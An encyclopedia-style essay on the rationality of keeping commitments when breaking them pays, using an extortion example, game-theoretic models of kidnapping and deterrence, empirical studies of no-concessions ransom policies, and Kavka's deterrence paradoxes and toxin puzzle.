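# Whether it is rational to keep a commitment once breaking it pays

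## The problem, with a worked case of extortion

Whether it is rational to keep a commitment once breaking it pays is a question in the theory of rational choice, the branch of philosophy and economics concerned with what an agent should do given its aims and beliefs. The question arises because some commitments are useful only when other people know about them. The United States has a public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists, in the hope that they will look elsewhere for money. A nuclear power announces that it will retaliate if attacked, to deter attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates Thomas Hobbes's political theory with a neighbour who helps another build a house in return for a promise of the same help later.

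In all of these cases, the agent benefits early, because of what others expect it to do. The drawback comes later, and only if the agent has to do it. By then the agent may do better by going back on its word, because the neighbour already has his house, and a country in ruins gains nothing by ruining another. Economists call a judgment made before the situation arises *ex ante*, and one made once it has arisen *ex post*. A commitment can be the best one to have ex ante and the worst one to keep ex post, without either judgment being mistaken.

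Refusing an extorter is the clearest example. Someone who breaks a promise lets down a person who relied on it, so moral reasons for keeping the promise mix with self-interested ones. Nobody owes an extorter a refusal, so if it is rational to refuse when paying would be cheaper, the reason must lie in the agent's own interests.

### The ransom case

Extortion means demanding something under threat of a harm that the extorter would otherwise have no reason to inflict. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. The button is useful to her only as a threat, since pressing it just makes her poorer.

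The most common modern form is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell back the key. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) reports that victims typically have 72 hours to pay, and that the price for an individual runs from $100 to $1,000. Estimates of the share of victims who paid the criminals behind CryptoLocker, an early and technically sound strain, range from 2% to 40%. Victims who pay often recover their files, and in 2015 an FBI agent publicly admitted that the bureau often advised people to pay. But organisations that pay also encourage further attacks on themselves and others, a problem that *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* examines.

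In a simpler case, an extorter demands D = 10 from a target and threatens a harm of H = 100. If the target refuses, the extorter carries out the threat with probability e = 0.5. D and H are measured in utility, which is how good or bad an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Their sizes matter as well as their order, because the next step multiplies them by probabilities.

The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. No outcome here is a gain, so we can compare expected losses and prefer the smaller. Paying loses 10 for certain. Refusing loses 100 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of 50. A *straightforward maximizer*, an agent that picks at each moment the act with the best expected result from then on, therefore pays. It would pay any sum below 50. Wishing that the extorter had never called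 would not change its choice.

### Reasoning from the last move to the first

The extorter can make this calculation too. When players move in turn and each sees the earlier moves, a player can start at the final move, work out what whoever moves there would choose, and then work back one move at a time, taking the later choices as settled. Game theorists call this backward induction. It yields a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which every player does what is best for itself from each point onward, including points that play never reaches.

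In the ransom case, the extorter first either threatens the target or leaves it alone. A threatened target then decides whether to pay, and the extorter carries out the threat or abandons it. If the chance of execution is fixed at one half, the target pays, because it loses 10 by paying and an expected 50 by refusing. The extorter foresees this and makes the threat. So reasoning correctly at its own move makes the target worth threatening.

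The target would do much better under another pair of plans, in which it plans to refuse every demand and the extorter, foreseeing that, makes none. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its own plan while the other's stayed the same. Backward induction still rules the pair out, because the target would not want to refuse if a demand were made. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether ruling it out is right.

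Backward induction is also a problem for the extorter. Carrying out a threat usually costs something, and by then the victim has already refused. In the *Game Theory* entry, a landowner threatens to build a stinking sewage plant unless his neighbour sells him her land. Building it would damage his own property too, so she should ignore him. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, show that in general a threat that is costly to carry out cannot extract money when nothing binds the threatener to it. On this reasoning, e should be zero and the ransom case should never arise.

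Extortion does happen, so a model of it has to put the credibility in somewhere. The economist Reinhard Selten did so openly in his 1976 model of kidnapping, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping Model*, set out and extend. A kidnapper demands D and the family offers some amount C, up to D. Selten showed that his kidnapper never gains by killing the hostage, and so he added a chance that the kidnapper does it anyway, out of what he treated as a non-rational impulse:

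α = a · (1 − C/D)

Here α is the probability of the killing and a is a constant between 0 and 1. Full payment reduces the probability to zero, and an offer of nothing leaves it at a. The e in the ransom case is the same constant, but that case leaves out partial offers. With a = 0.5 and a loss of 100, and ignoring the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, Selten's solution gives an optimal demand of about 33. A demand of 10 is well below the most that such a target would pay in full.

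Cartwright and colleagues, who apply the model to ransomware, add that the victim's belief about this probability matters, rather than its true value. An extorter therefore has a reason to seem irrational, and according to *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), a reputation for irrational aggression can support a higher ransom. An extorter can also make a threat credible without seeming irrational. The sewage landowner could sign a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with a clause releasing him only if he gets the land. In an example from *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an extorter with twenty targets may want one of them to resist, because burning down one shop makes the other nineteen owners more likely to comply. Credibility also depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the extorter. Alice's button does Bob twenty times the damage that it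 does her. If it wiped out her own $10,000 too, her threat would lack credibility, according to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*.

In the ransom case, the figure of one half represents all of this, and it is a generous assumption about the extorter.

### What a known refuser gains

Paying and refusing are *acts*, each done at a particular time. When the extorter decides whether to threaten a target, the act has not yet happened, so he has to go by something already true of the target. It might be an *intention*, a decision already made about what to do later. It might be a *disposition*, a settled tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation, which people can have without ever deciding on it, as some stubborn people do. Or it might be a *policy*, a complete rule saying what to do in every possible situation. Game theorists mean much the same by a strategy, which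 the *Game Theory* entry defines as a predetermined "program of play".

A target can intend to refuse, or have a policy of refusing, without being disposed to refuse. A shopkeeper may sincerely intend to refuse but lose his nerve when the men arrive. A company may have a written no-ransom policy but a finance director who is disposed to pay. The extorter needs to find out the target's disposition, because it determines what the target will do.

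Now compare a straightforward maximizer with a refuser, an agent disposed to turn down every demand of this kind. Assume that extorters always threaten the maximizer, since they know that it pays. Assume that they threaten the refuser only when they fail to recognise it. Let q, the *recognition probability*, be the chance that an extorter can tell in advance that its target will refuse. The refuser then meets a threat with probability 1 − q, and suffers the harm in a fraction e of those encounters, so its expected loss is

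(1 − q) · e · H

The maximizer loses D every time. The refuser does better when (1 − q) · e · H is smaller than D, or, rearranged, when

q > 1 − D / (e · H)

With the numbers above, the break-even point is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. If the extorter always carries out the threat, it rises to 1 − 10/100 = 0.9.

| Recognition probability q | Refuser's expected loss, e = 0.5 | Refuser's expected loss, e = 1 | Maximizer's loss |
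|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A refuser whom nobody can recognise is much worse off than someone who gives in. Being a refuser leaves him better off only if it deters more than four threats in five. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the demand. If the extorter asks for 40, a recognition probability above 0.2 is enough, but if he asks for 1, it has to exceed 0.98. Small demands backed by large harms are therefore the hardest to justify refusing, even ex ante.

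The result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that extorters reach everybody, which real extorters do not. This makes no difference if they reach payers and unrecognised refusers equally often, because both losses then shrink by the same factor. But if they threatened only half of the payers and still threatened every refuser they failed to spot, the break-even point would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The case also assumes that extorters sometimes take a refuser for a payer but never a payer for a refuser. If a maximizer could pass for a refuser, it would lose less than 10 on average, and the advantage of really being a refuser would shrink.

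The shop-burning extorter breaks another assumption, since he may deliberately target a known refuser to intimidate the others. The ransom case also assumes that payment ends the matter. If paying once led to further demands that cost the target another 40 or more, even a straightforward maximizer would have no reason to pay, and reputation would remove the conflict between ex ante and ex post. The ransom case leaves out such effects to keep the conflict in view.

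### Bribes

Bribery produces a similar conflict. A bribe is an offer of a benefit, on top of what the recipient would otherwise have had, in return for something the recipient ought not to do. The difference from a threat lies in what happens after a refusal. In the comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws in its entry on coercion, a passer-by who refuses a robber ends up worse off than she would normally be, and a customer who turns down a salesman's holiday package is just where she was. Someone who refuses a bribe is in the customer's position. (What counts as "normally" is open to argument, and some proposals are hard to classify for that reason.)

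Suppose a warehouse owner hires only guards he expects to turn down bribes, and the job is worth 30 to the guard he picks. One night a thief offers her 10 to leave a door unlocked, and she is sure nobody will ever find out. Once the thief makes the offer, she gains 10 by accepting and nothing by refusing. But before she was hired, being someone who would refuse was worth 30 to her, as long as the owner could tell.

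In the ransom case, a target known to refuse to give in to threats benefits because people stop making them. The guard, by contrast, gains nothing when no one offers her bribes. She benefits from her honesty because a third person relies on it.

### Two questions that look like one

When q is 0.9, the refuser's expected loss before any threat is 5, compared with the maximizer's loss of 10. But one time in ten, an extorter misjudges the refuser and makes the threat. Refusing then has an expected loss of 50 and paying costs 10, as for anybody else, and nothing physically prevents the refuser from paying. Collins says in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a commitment must be observable and irreversible to change the other side's behaviour. The recognition probability roughly covers observability, but nothing in the ransom case makes the commitment irreversible except the refuser's own character.

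Whether it is rational to acquire the disposition to refuse is a separate question from whether it is rational to act on it once a threat has arrived. The break-even formula answers the first question, under its assumptions. It has no bearing on the second, because by the time a threat arrives the extorter has already either recognised the refuser or failed to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a story of Derek Parfit's that shows how the answers might differ. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man expects that the robber will probably kill them all even if he obeys, to get rid of the witnesses. He takes a drug that makes people briefly irrational, and soon he is reeling about the room, inviting the robber to shoot. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best course is to leave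 before the police come. It was rational for the man to take the drug because the irrational behavior it caused made the threats useless.

One view is that every useful disposition to refuse is like the drug in being worth having but irrational to act on. Its defenders have to explain how a clear-headed agent could acquire such a disposition without the drug, knowing that it will see every reason to pay when the time comes. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued, in different ways, that having adopted a plan can itself make it rational to carry the plan out, even when the agent would choose differently if deciding afresh. In the ransom case, defenders of that view have to explain what reason the one unlucky refuser in ten has to accept an expected loss of 50 when paying 10 would end the matter.

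## Reputation, repetition and binding devices

A straightforward maximizer would often have ordinary reasons to refuse an extorter. He would refuse if he had arranged beforehand that paying was impossible or would bring a heavy penalty. He would also refuse if enough later extorters were going to treat him according to what he did now.

### Binding devices

A binding device is an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. When he hears the song he does beg, but the ropes hold him.

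Many binding devices guard against a change of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes people who always plan to save for retirement but, each time they could save, prefer to spend the money on one more small indulgence, because rewards grow more attractive as they get closer. A pension scheme that deducts the money from their wages keeps them from spending it. The target of extortion, by contrast, wants to lose as little as possible throughout, and only his circumstances change. A binding device helps him only if the extorter learns of it before making the threat.

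The economist Thomas Schelling made binding devices central to the theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but he wants to pay only $16,000. He can't get that price just by announcing that he will go no higher, because the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

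Schelling applied the idea to promises too. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go but fears that the victim will then identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to some disgraceful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could ruin the other.

In the ransom case, a penalty for paying could serve the same purpose as the house buyer's bet. A fine of more than 40 makes refusing the cheaper option if the authorities always discover the payment. If they discover one payment in four, the fine has to exceed 160. A device that the extorter does not know about is worse than none. A shopkeeper who has a time-lock safe but no sign announcing it still gets robbed, and he can no longer buy his way out.

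These devices remove the conflict between ex ante and ex post judgments without settling which should prevail. Odysseus is tied to the mast, so he does not choose to stay on the ship. The buyer who turns down a price of $17,000 avoids a loss of $2,000.

### The chain-store paradox

Most targets of extortion have no binding device. Some face a long series of extorters. Selten showed in 1978 that backward induction does not support refusing the early ones to discourage the rest, although common sense suggests doing so.

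In Selten's chain-store paradox, a chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens, the chain can tolerate the shop, and they earn 2 each, or it can start a price war, and they both earn 0. The chain is in the position of an extorter's target, since the rival's entry corresponds to a threat and the price war to a costly refusal.

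In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain tolerates the rival and earns 2 instead of the 0 it would earn from a price war. The last rival foresees this and enters the market regardless of what happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot influence the twentieth, and the chain tolerates the nineteenth rival as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain earns 40 in total. If it had fought the first three rivals, deterred the next fourteen and tolerated the last three, it would have earned 76. Selten accepted the induction as logically correct but wrote that he would fight if he were playing the chain.

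The induction rests on subgame perfection. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, builds his account of conflict between states on the same requirement, and criticises the classical deterrence theorists of the Cold War for dropping it when it suited them. In his view, they had to assume that states are rational when being deterred and irrational when threatening mutual destruction. He also works through a game in which the challenger, like the landowner with the sewage plant, would not carry out its threat, so the defender can resist and the challenger never starts. Similarly, in the ransom case, anyone who thought the extorter would act on fewer than one threat in ten would refuse without needing a reputation. Deterrence fails when the extorter's threat is credible and the target's refusal is not, and repeating the encounter 20 times does not change this.

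### How a small doubt restores deterrence

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published much the same answer. They supposed that the rivals are slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. With a small probability p, the chain is a committed type that fights every entrant, perhaps because its owner enjoys price wars. Otherwise it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs above. The rivals can judge which type it is only by what it has done so far.

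In Selten's example, the last rival earns 2 if he opens and the chain tolerates him, 0 if he opens and it fights, and 1 if he stays out. He therefore opens only if he thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. An ordinary chain never fights in the last town, so his estimate of that chance is the probability he assigns to the chain being the committed type.

If an ordinary chain tolerates the rival in the second-to-last town, it reveals that it is ordinary, the last rival opens too, and the chain earns 2 + 2 = 4 from the two towns. If it fights and this keeps the last rival out, it earns 0 + 5 = 5, so it has a reason to fight. But if every ordinary chain fought, the last rival would learn nothing from seeing a fight. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights some of the time, just often enough that a rival who has seen a fight believes there is a one-half chance that the chain is the committed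 type.

Suppose that p is 0.3 at this point. The committed type always fights, which contributes 0.3 to the chance of a fight. For a fight to leave the last rival at even odds, ordinary chains must contribute another 0.3, and they do so by fighting three times in seven, since 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. The total chance of a fight is then 0.6, and the second-last rival stays out. (The last rival, at even odds, is indifferent. He stays out two times in three, which makes fighting worth 4 to an ordinary chain, the same as tolerating.)

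The chance of a fight in the second-last town is 2p, so a p of one quarter is enough to deter the rival there. The p needed halves with each town further back. With 20 towns and a p of only 1%, the first 14 rivals all stay out. Rivals start to enter only in the last six towns, and an ordinary chain can expect to earn 82 instead of 40.

An ordinary chain in this model is a straightforward maximizer throughout, and it fights because giving in would reveal this. The committed type need not exist, as long as the rivals think it might. The model's weakness is that its result depends heavily on which type the rivals imagine. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, in a long enough game, a suitable choice of imagined type can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. So the model explains how a reputation for refusing can last, but it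 doesn't predict that one will.

Building a reputation is also harder to justify in the ransom case than in Selten's. Fighting costs the chain 2, and each rival it deters is worth 3. Refusing leaves the target 40 worse off than paying, and each later demand it prevents saves him only 10. If four or fewer extorters are still to come, he cannot gain by refusing, even if it deters them all. If only half of the later extorters hear of the refusal, there must be more than eight of them for him to gain.

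A target may not know how many extorters are coming. Let r be the chance, after each encounter, that there will be another. Suppose that a single payment brings a demand from every later extorter, and that steady refusal brings none. Always paying then has an expected cost of 10/(1 − r), while refusing costs 50 once, so refusing is cheaper when r is above 0.8. The recognition probability q had to pass the same threshold, 1 − D/(e · H), but r concerns how many extorters lie ahead rather than what they can detect.

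### Do no-concessions policies deter kidnappers?

Governments are well placed to build this kind of reputation because they face kidnappers repeatedly. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) traces the American policy to President Nixon's response to a single incident, which grew into a general rule. In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard the news and within hours murdered both Americans and a Belgian official.

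The best quantitative case for refusing concessions to kidnappers comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries between 1978 and 2013: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly make concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as random variation around an underlying rate and estimates when that rate shifted. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period.

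Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that each hostage recovered through a concession leads to roughly one more abduction. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an earlier estimate by Brandt and Sandler of two to three. The wide gap between estimates by some of the same researchers suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

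Brandt and colleagues concluded that the United States and Britain, by holding to their policy of refusing concessions, avoided an 87% rise in the rate at which terrorists abducted their citizens. This estimate is indirect, because nobody can observe the kidnappings that did not happen. Americans remained the most frequent victims, with 84 taken since 2001 by Sandler's count, and he expects terrorists to go on taking them for publicity. The two groups of countries also differed less in practice than in policy. Jenkins reports from the study that kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases after 2001, against 23.8% for the ten conceding countries, though other governments may have made some of the concessions in the American cases.

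Jenkins doubts that the policy deters kidnappers, who may not know about it, believe it or care. They had reason to disbelieve it in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Private families and companies have always been free to pay. Indifference seems to him the most important reason, because a group that wants publicity, a human shield or a grievance gets it from an American hostage whether or not Washington pays. Kidnappers also often seize whoever is within reach, without knowing their nationality. In the ransom case, this means q is low, because the extorter picks his target before learning what kind of target it is.

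Other counts support him. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a think-tank study of Western hostages taken since 2001, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken: 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. But raw totals are a poor test of deterrence because they don't account for how many citizens of each country were living and working within the kidnappers' reach, and Americans are in most places. The numbers are also small, at about eight kidnappings of Americans a year since 1970. Such figures could easily hide an effect of the size that Brandt and colleagues estimated.

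Jenkins concludes from historical cases that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal prevents it, though he admits that this conclusion is tentative. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped that December. In Argentina the government refused to deal, and the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid ransoms that rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay also refused, and its guerrillas went on kidnapping, often for publicity. Jenkins thinks that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their groups matters more than whether a government makes concessions or refuses.

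The harm from refusal is easier to see. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Hostility to the United States probably explains part of the difference. Still, if a known refuser is kidnapped anyway, the kidnappers seem more likely to carry out their threat, whereas the break-even formula used the same e for everyone.

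### Making payment harder by law

A government can keep to a policy of refusing ransom because it expects more kidnappings, but a victim's family usually expects no more, so it is in the family's interest to pay. Italy tried to prevent such payments with a binding device. Judges could already freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family, and a law of March 1991 made the freeze mandatory and restricted insurance against kidnapping.

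Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared in Italy, but most of the fall came before the freeze was compulsory, which weakens the case that the law caused it. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, the Calabrian mafia, counted 511 kidnappings nationally from 1974 to 1984, or 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, or ten a year. They treat the law as one factor among several, along with police action, pressure from voters and the growing attraction of the drugs trade. Jenkins saw little apparent effect in Italy or Colombia from outlawing payment. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, by contrast, argue in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay does reduce the number of kidnappings, but warn that it may also affect how long they last and how many victims die.

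The evidence conflicts on whether the freeze made kidnappings shorter or longer. Detotto and colleagues examined 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, and found that policies meant to stop families paying were associated with significantly shorter captivity. Their data leave out 28 cases in which the victim died, so if the freeze led kidnappers to kill more often, their results would not show it. Comparing cases before and after 1991 also captures the effects of whatever else changed in those years. The sponsors of a bill in the Italian Parliament believed that the freeze had made kidnappings longer. They argued that families had refused to work with the magistrates and had opened secret channels to the kidnappers, sometimes raising the money from criminals. A document from the Italian Senate takes the opposite view, citing the numbers as proof that the law was a deterrent.

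The best-known failure was the kidnapping of Giuseppe Soffiantini, a businessman whose captors held him for 237 days and cut off part of each ear. They demanded ten billion lire, about £3.4 million, and The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that they collected half despite the freeze. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* describes how such cases led a Green senator, Luigi Manconi, to propose making ransom payments legal again.

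Governments now face the same choice over ransomware. North Carolina and Florida prohibit state and local public bodies from paying. In July 2025 the British government said it intended to ban payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water companies, and to require other businesses to notify it before they paid. A ban that covers only some victims gives attackers a reason to switch to the others, as the Argentine guerrillas did, and hospitals that cannot pay may suffer longer outages in the meantime. Its effect also depends on attackers knowing whom it covers, and many of them, like many kidnappers, identify their victims only after attacking.

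### Where reputation runs out

Reputation gives a maximizer no reason to refuse in the last encounter. An ordinary chain tolerates the rival in the twentieth and last town, even if it fought every earlier rival with a price war, because there are no later rivals to deter. A company that is about to close is in the same position when criminals encrypt its files, and so is an official who is blackmailed in his last week before retiring from public life. In the ransom case the problem begins earlier, because with four extorters still to come, refusing costs 40 and can save at most 40.

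Secrecy has a similar effect at any point in the series. Later extorters can respond only to what they find out, so a target who pays without anyone else hearing of it saves 40 and keeps his reputation for refusing. The United States came close to this in 1970, when it considered a ransom thinly disguised as a reward for information to free Dan Mitrione, an American official held by guerrillas in Uruguay. But the extorter always knows about the payment, and he can come back for more or tell his friends. Such deals can also become public, as the arms sales to Iran did in 1986. If these risks are small enough, a maximizer pays secretly and keeps refusing in public.

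A robber stops a traveller in a city she will never visit again. He knows nothing about her and will never speak of her to anyone who might meet her later. She has no reputation to protect and has done nothing beforehand to bind herself to refuse. If her refusal makes robbers slightly less inclined to target travellers, the benefit goes to other travellers. A straightforward maximizer in her place hands over the money. If it is rational for her to refuse, the reason cannot be anything she will gain afterwards.

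## Kavka: intentions that are useful to have and harmful to carry out

The robber might have left the traveller alone if he had seen that she firmly intended to refuse. Her intention would then have helped her without her ever acting on it. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka examined such intentions in nuclear deterrence, where acting on them would be catastrophic.

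Kavka describes a nation that can prevent a rival's nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must actually intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of civilians, set back the whole world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation recognises that punishing the leaders who ordered the attack could not justify retaliating.

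### Special Deterrent Situations

Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to apply a harmful sanction to innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. This intention would very probably deter the offence.
3. The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do about as much as the offence or less.
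4. If the offence did occur, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

The first condition is hard to meet, because deterrence depends only on what the wrongdoer believes, and a convincing bluff would usually be enough. Kavka therefore expected few real cases, though he allowed for exceptions such as a defender who lies badly or a government that decides collectively. In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he rewrote the third condition to require that a weighing of harms and probabilities substantially favour having the intention. The amounts of harm alone could not settle that, just as the sizes of D and H alone do not settle whether to refuse in the ransom case.

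The argument also needs a moral assumption. Kavka assumes, as utilitarianism does, that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, but only when an enormous amount is at stake, comparable to the lives of a very large number of people. The assumption applies only when the agent is trying to avoid harm rather than produce benefits, and only when people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent fails to do the most useful act. That act must also carry at most a small risk that the agent will go on to do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

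This last restriction is a concession to absolutists, who hold that such acts are always wrong. Kavka acknowledges that an absolutist could still escape the paradoxes by also forbidding people to intend evil acts or to risk doing them.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form the intention to do something one knows would be wrong. By the fourth condition, retaliating would be wrong. But forming the intention to retaliate very probably prevents a catastrophe, at a small risk of having to choose whether to carry it out, so under the moral assumption it is right to form it.

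This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. It is one of his three "bridge principles", which connect moral judgments about acts with moral judgments about people and their states of mind. The principle is hard to give up, because we think a man who plans a murder is as bad as a murderer even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. We think much the same of a man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, even if the insult never comes.

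Kavka thinks the principle seems obvious because an intention normally matters only through the act it leads to. The man who intends to kill his neighbour, for example, gets nothing from his intention except a readiness to kill. But some intentions also have *autonomous effects*, which occur whether or not anyone carries the intention out. The most important are effects on what other people do. A defender wants the intention to retaliate entirely for its autonomous effects, and may have no wish to retaliate.

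The philosopher James Sterba objected that a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money also expects not to have to shoot, but his intention is still plainly wrong. Kavka replied that the gunman is not preventing a serious injustice, and that his threat would no longer be so clearly wrong if you had stolen the money from him and he needed it for an emergency operation to save his child. This seems a fair answer, though it relies on a much stranger example than Sterba's. It also gives a reason for treating a defender's threat differently from an extorter's, although both are conditional intentions to do harm.

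### Why a good and rational agent cannot form the intention

The second paradox is that an agent who is both rational and morally good cannot form the intention to retaliate, even when forming it would be right. A defender who knows it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate is not morally good if it doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive, and not rational if it does but is still disposed to retaliate. A vengeful leader can form the intention because he cares more about punishing the attackers than about the innocent people who would die.

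Here only a morally worse person can do the right thing, which conflicts with the Right-Good Principle that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

A good person might still force himself to pledge that he will retaliate. Kavka counts this as trying to form the intention. Even if the pledge produced a disposition to retaliate, the disposition would not be a rational intention, because it would not rest on the person's view of the reasons for retaliating. Kavka traces the problem to an intention being both the end of one act, forming it, and the start of another, carrying it out. Usually both acts are sensible or neither is. But a small country may deter a large one by being disposed to resist any invasion, even where resisting would be suicidal. Acquiring that disposition serves the country's aims, though acting on it would not.

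Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, agrees with Kavka that it can be rational to intend to retaliate when retaliating would be irrational, but denies that a fully rational agent therefore cannot form the intention. He compares rationality to fragility. A glass is still fragile even if it would survive a blow in freak conditions that altered its chemistry. Similarly, an agent might be fully rational even though she would act irrationally in one situation that she does everything she can to avoid. Kroon also denies that a rational agent can form a conditional intention only by first checking that the act would be rational if the condition arose.

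The comparison with glass is a reasonable answer to the charge that anyone with a deterrent intention must already be irrational. It does less to explain how someone who foresees every reason against retaliating could come to have the intention. One of Kroon's examples is a woman who would become dangerously psychotic if anyone did a certain thing to her, and who declines treatment because the danger deters people from doing it. She is rational to decline, but Kroon admits that she does not *intend* to behave as she would when psychotic.

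### When it is right to make oneself worse

Kavka's third paradox is that it can be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, if that would let him form an intention that it would be right to have but that a good person cannot form. This contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous.

A country that doubts the credibility of its own threats can hand control to a vengeful commander, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka points out that it could also hand control to its own future self, altered so that it would be willing to retaliate. An individual cannot change himself in this way just by deciding to. He has to expose himself to something that will change his values, as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a good college in the hope of picking up his classmates' habits.

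One objection is that such attempts would usually fail, so bluffing would be a better plan. Kavka answers that a defender can bluff and try to change himself at the same time, and that even a small chance of success is worth having when the threatened disaster is bad enough. Some defenders may already have the intention, and for them the argument leads to the equally odd conclusion that it would be wrong to reform.

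Thomas Nagel claimed that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, since doing what is justified preserves that integrity. Kavka replies that a person can be justified in starting a process that later makes him morally worse. Similarly, the man in Parfit's story was rational to take a drug that made him irrational. Kavka's reply seems right, although it does not make self-corruption more attractive. He notes that when self-corruption is justified, we tend to admire a person who sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails more than one who succeeds or one who refuses.

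Kavka did not claim to have solved the paradoxes. A strict utilitarian can accept all three and drop the bridge principles. Someone who thinks that only character and will matter can reject the assumption about consequences. Kavka thought both positions were too one-sided to fit what most people believe.

### The toxin puzzle

The nuclear example mixes moral questions with questions about rationality, and the threat matters only because an enemy may respond to it. Kavka (1983) removed these complications in *The Toxin Puzzle*. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. Once she has the money, she is free to change her mind and keep it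 without drinking the toxin.

She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, so fear of the toxin does not stop her from intending to drink it. At midnight she can already predict that, by tomorrow afternoon, either the money will be in her account or it won't, and drinking the toxin can only make her ill. She expects to see this just as clearly tomorrow and to do what she then has most reason to do, so she expects not to drink. If she is convinced that she won't drink, she does not intend to. Planning to form the intention now and abandon it in the morning doesn't help, because anyone with that plan does not intend to drink either.

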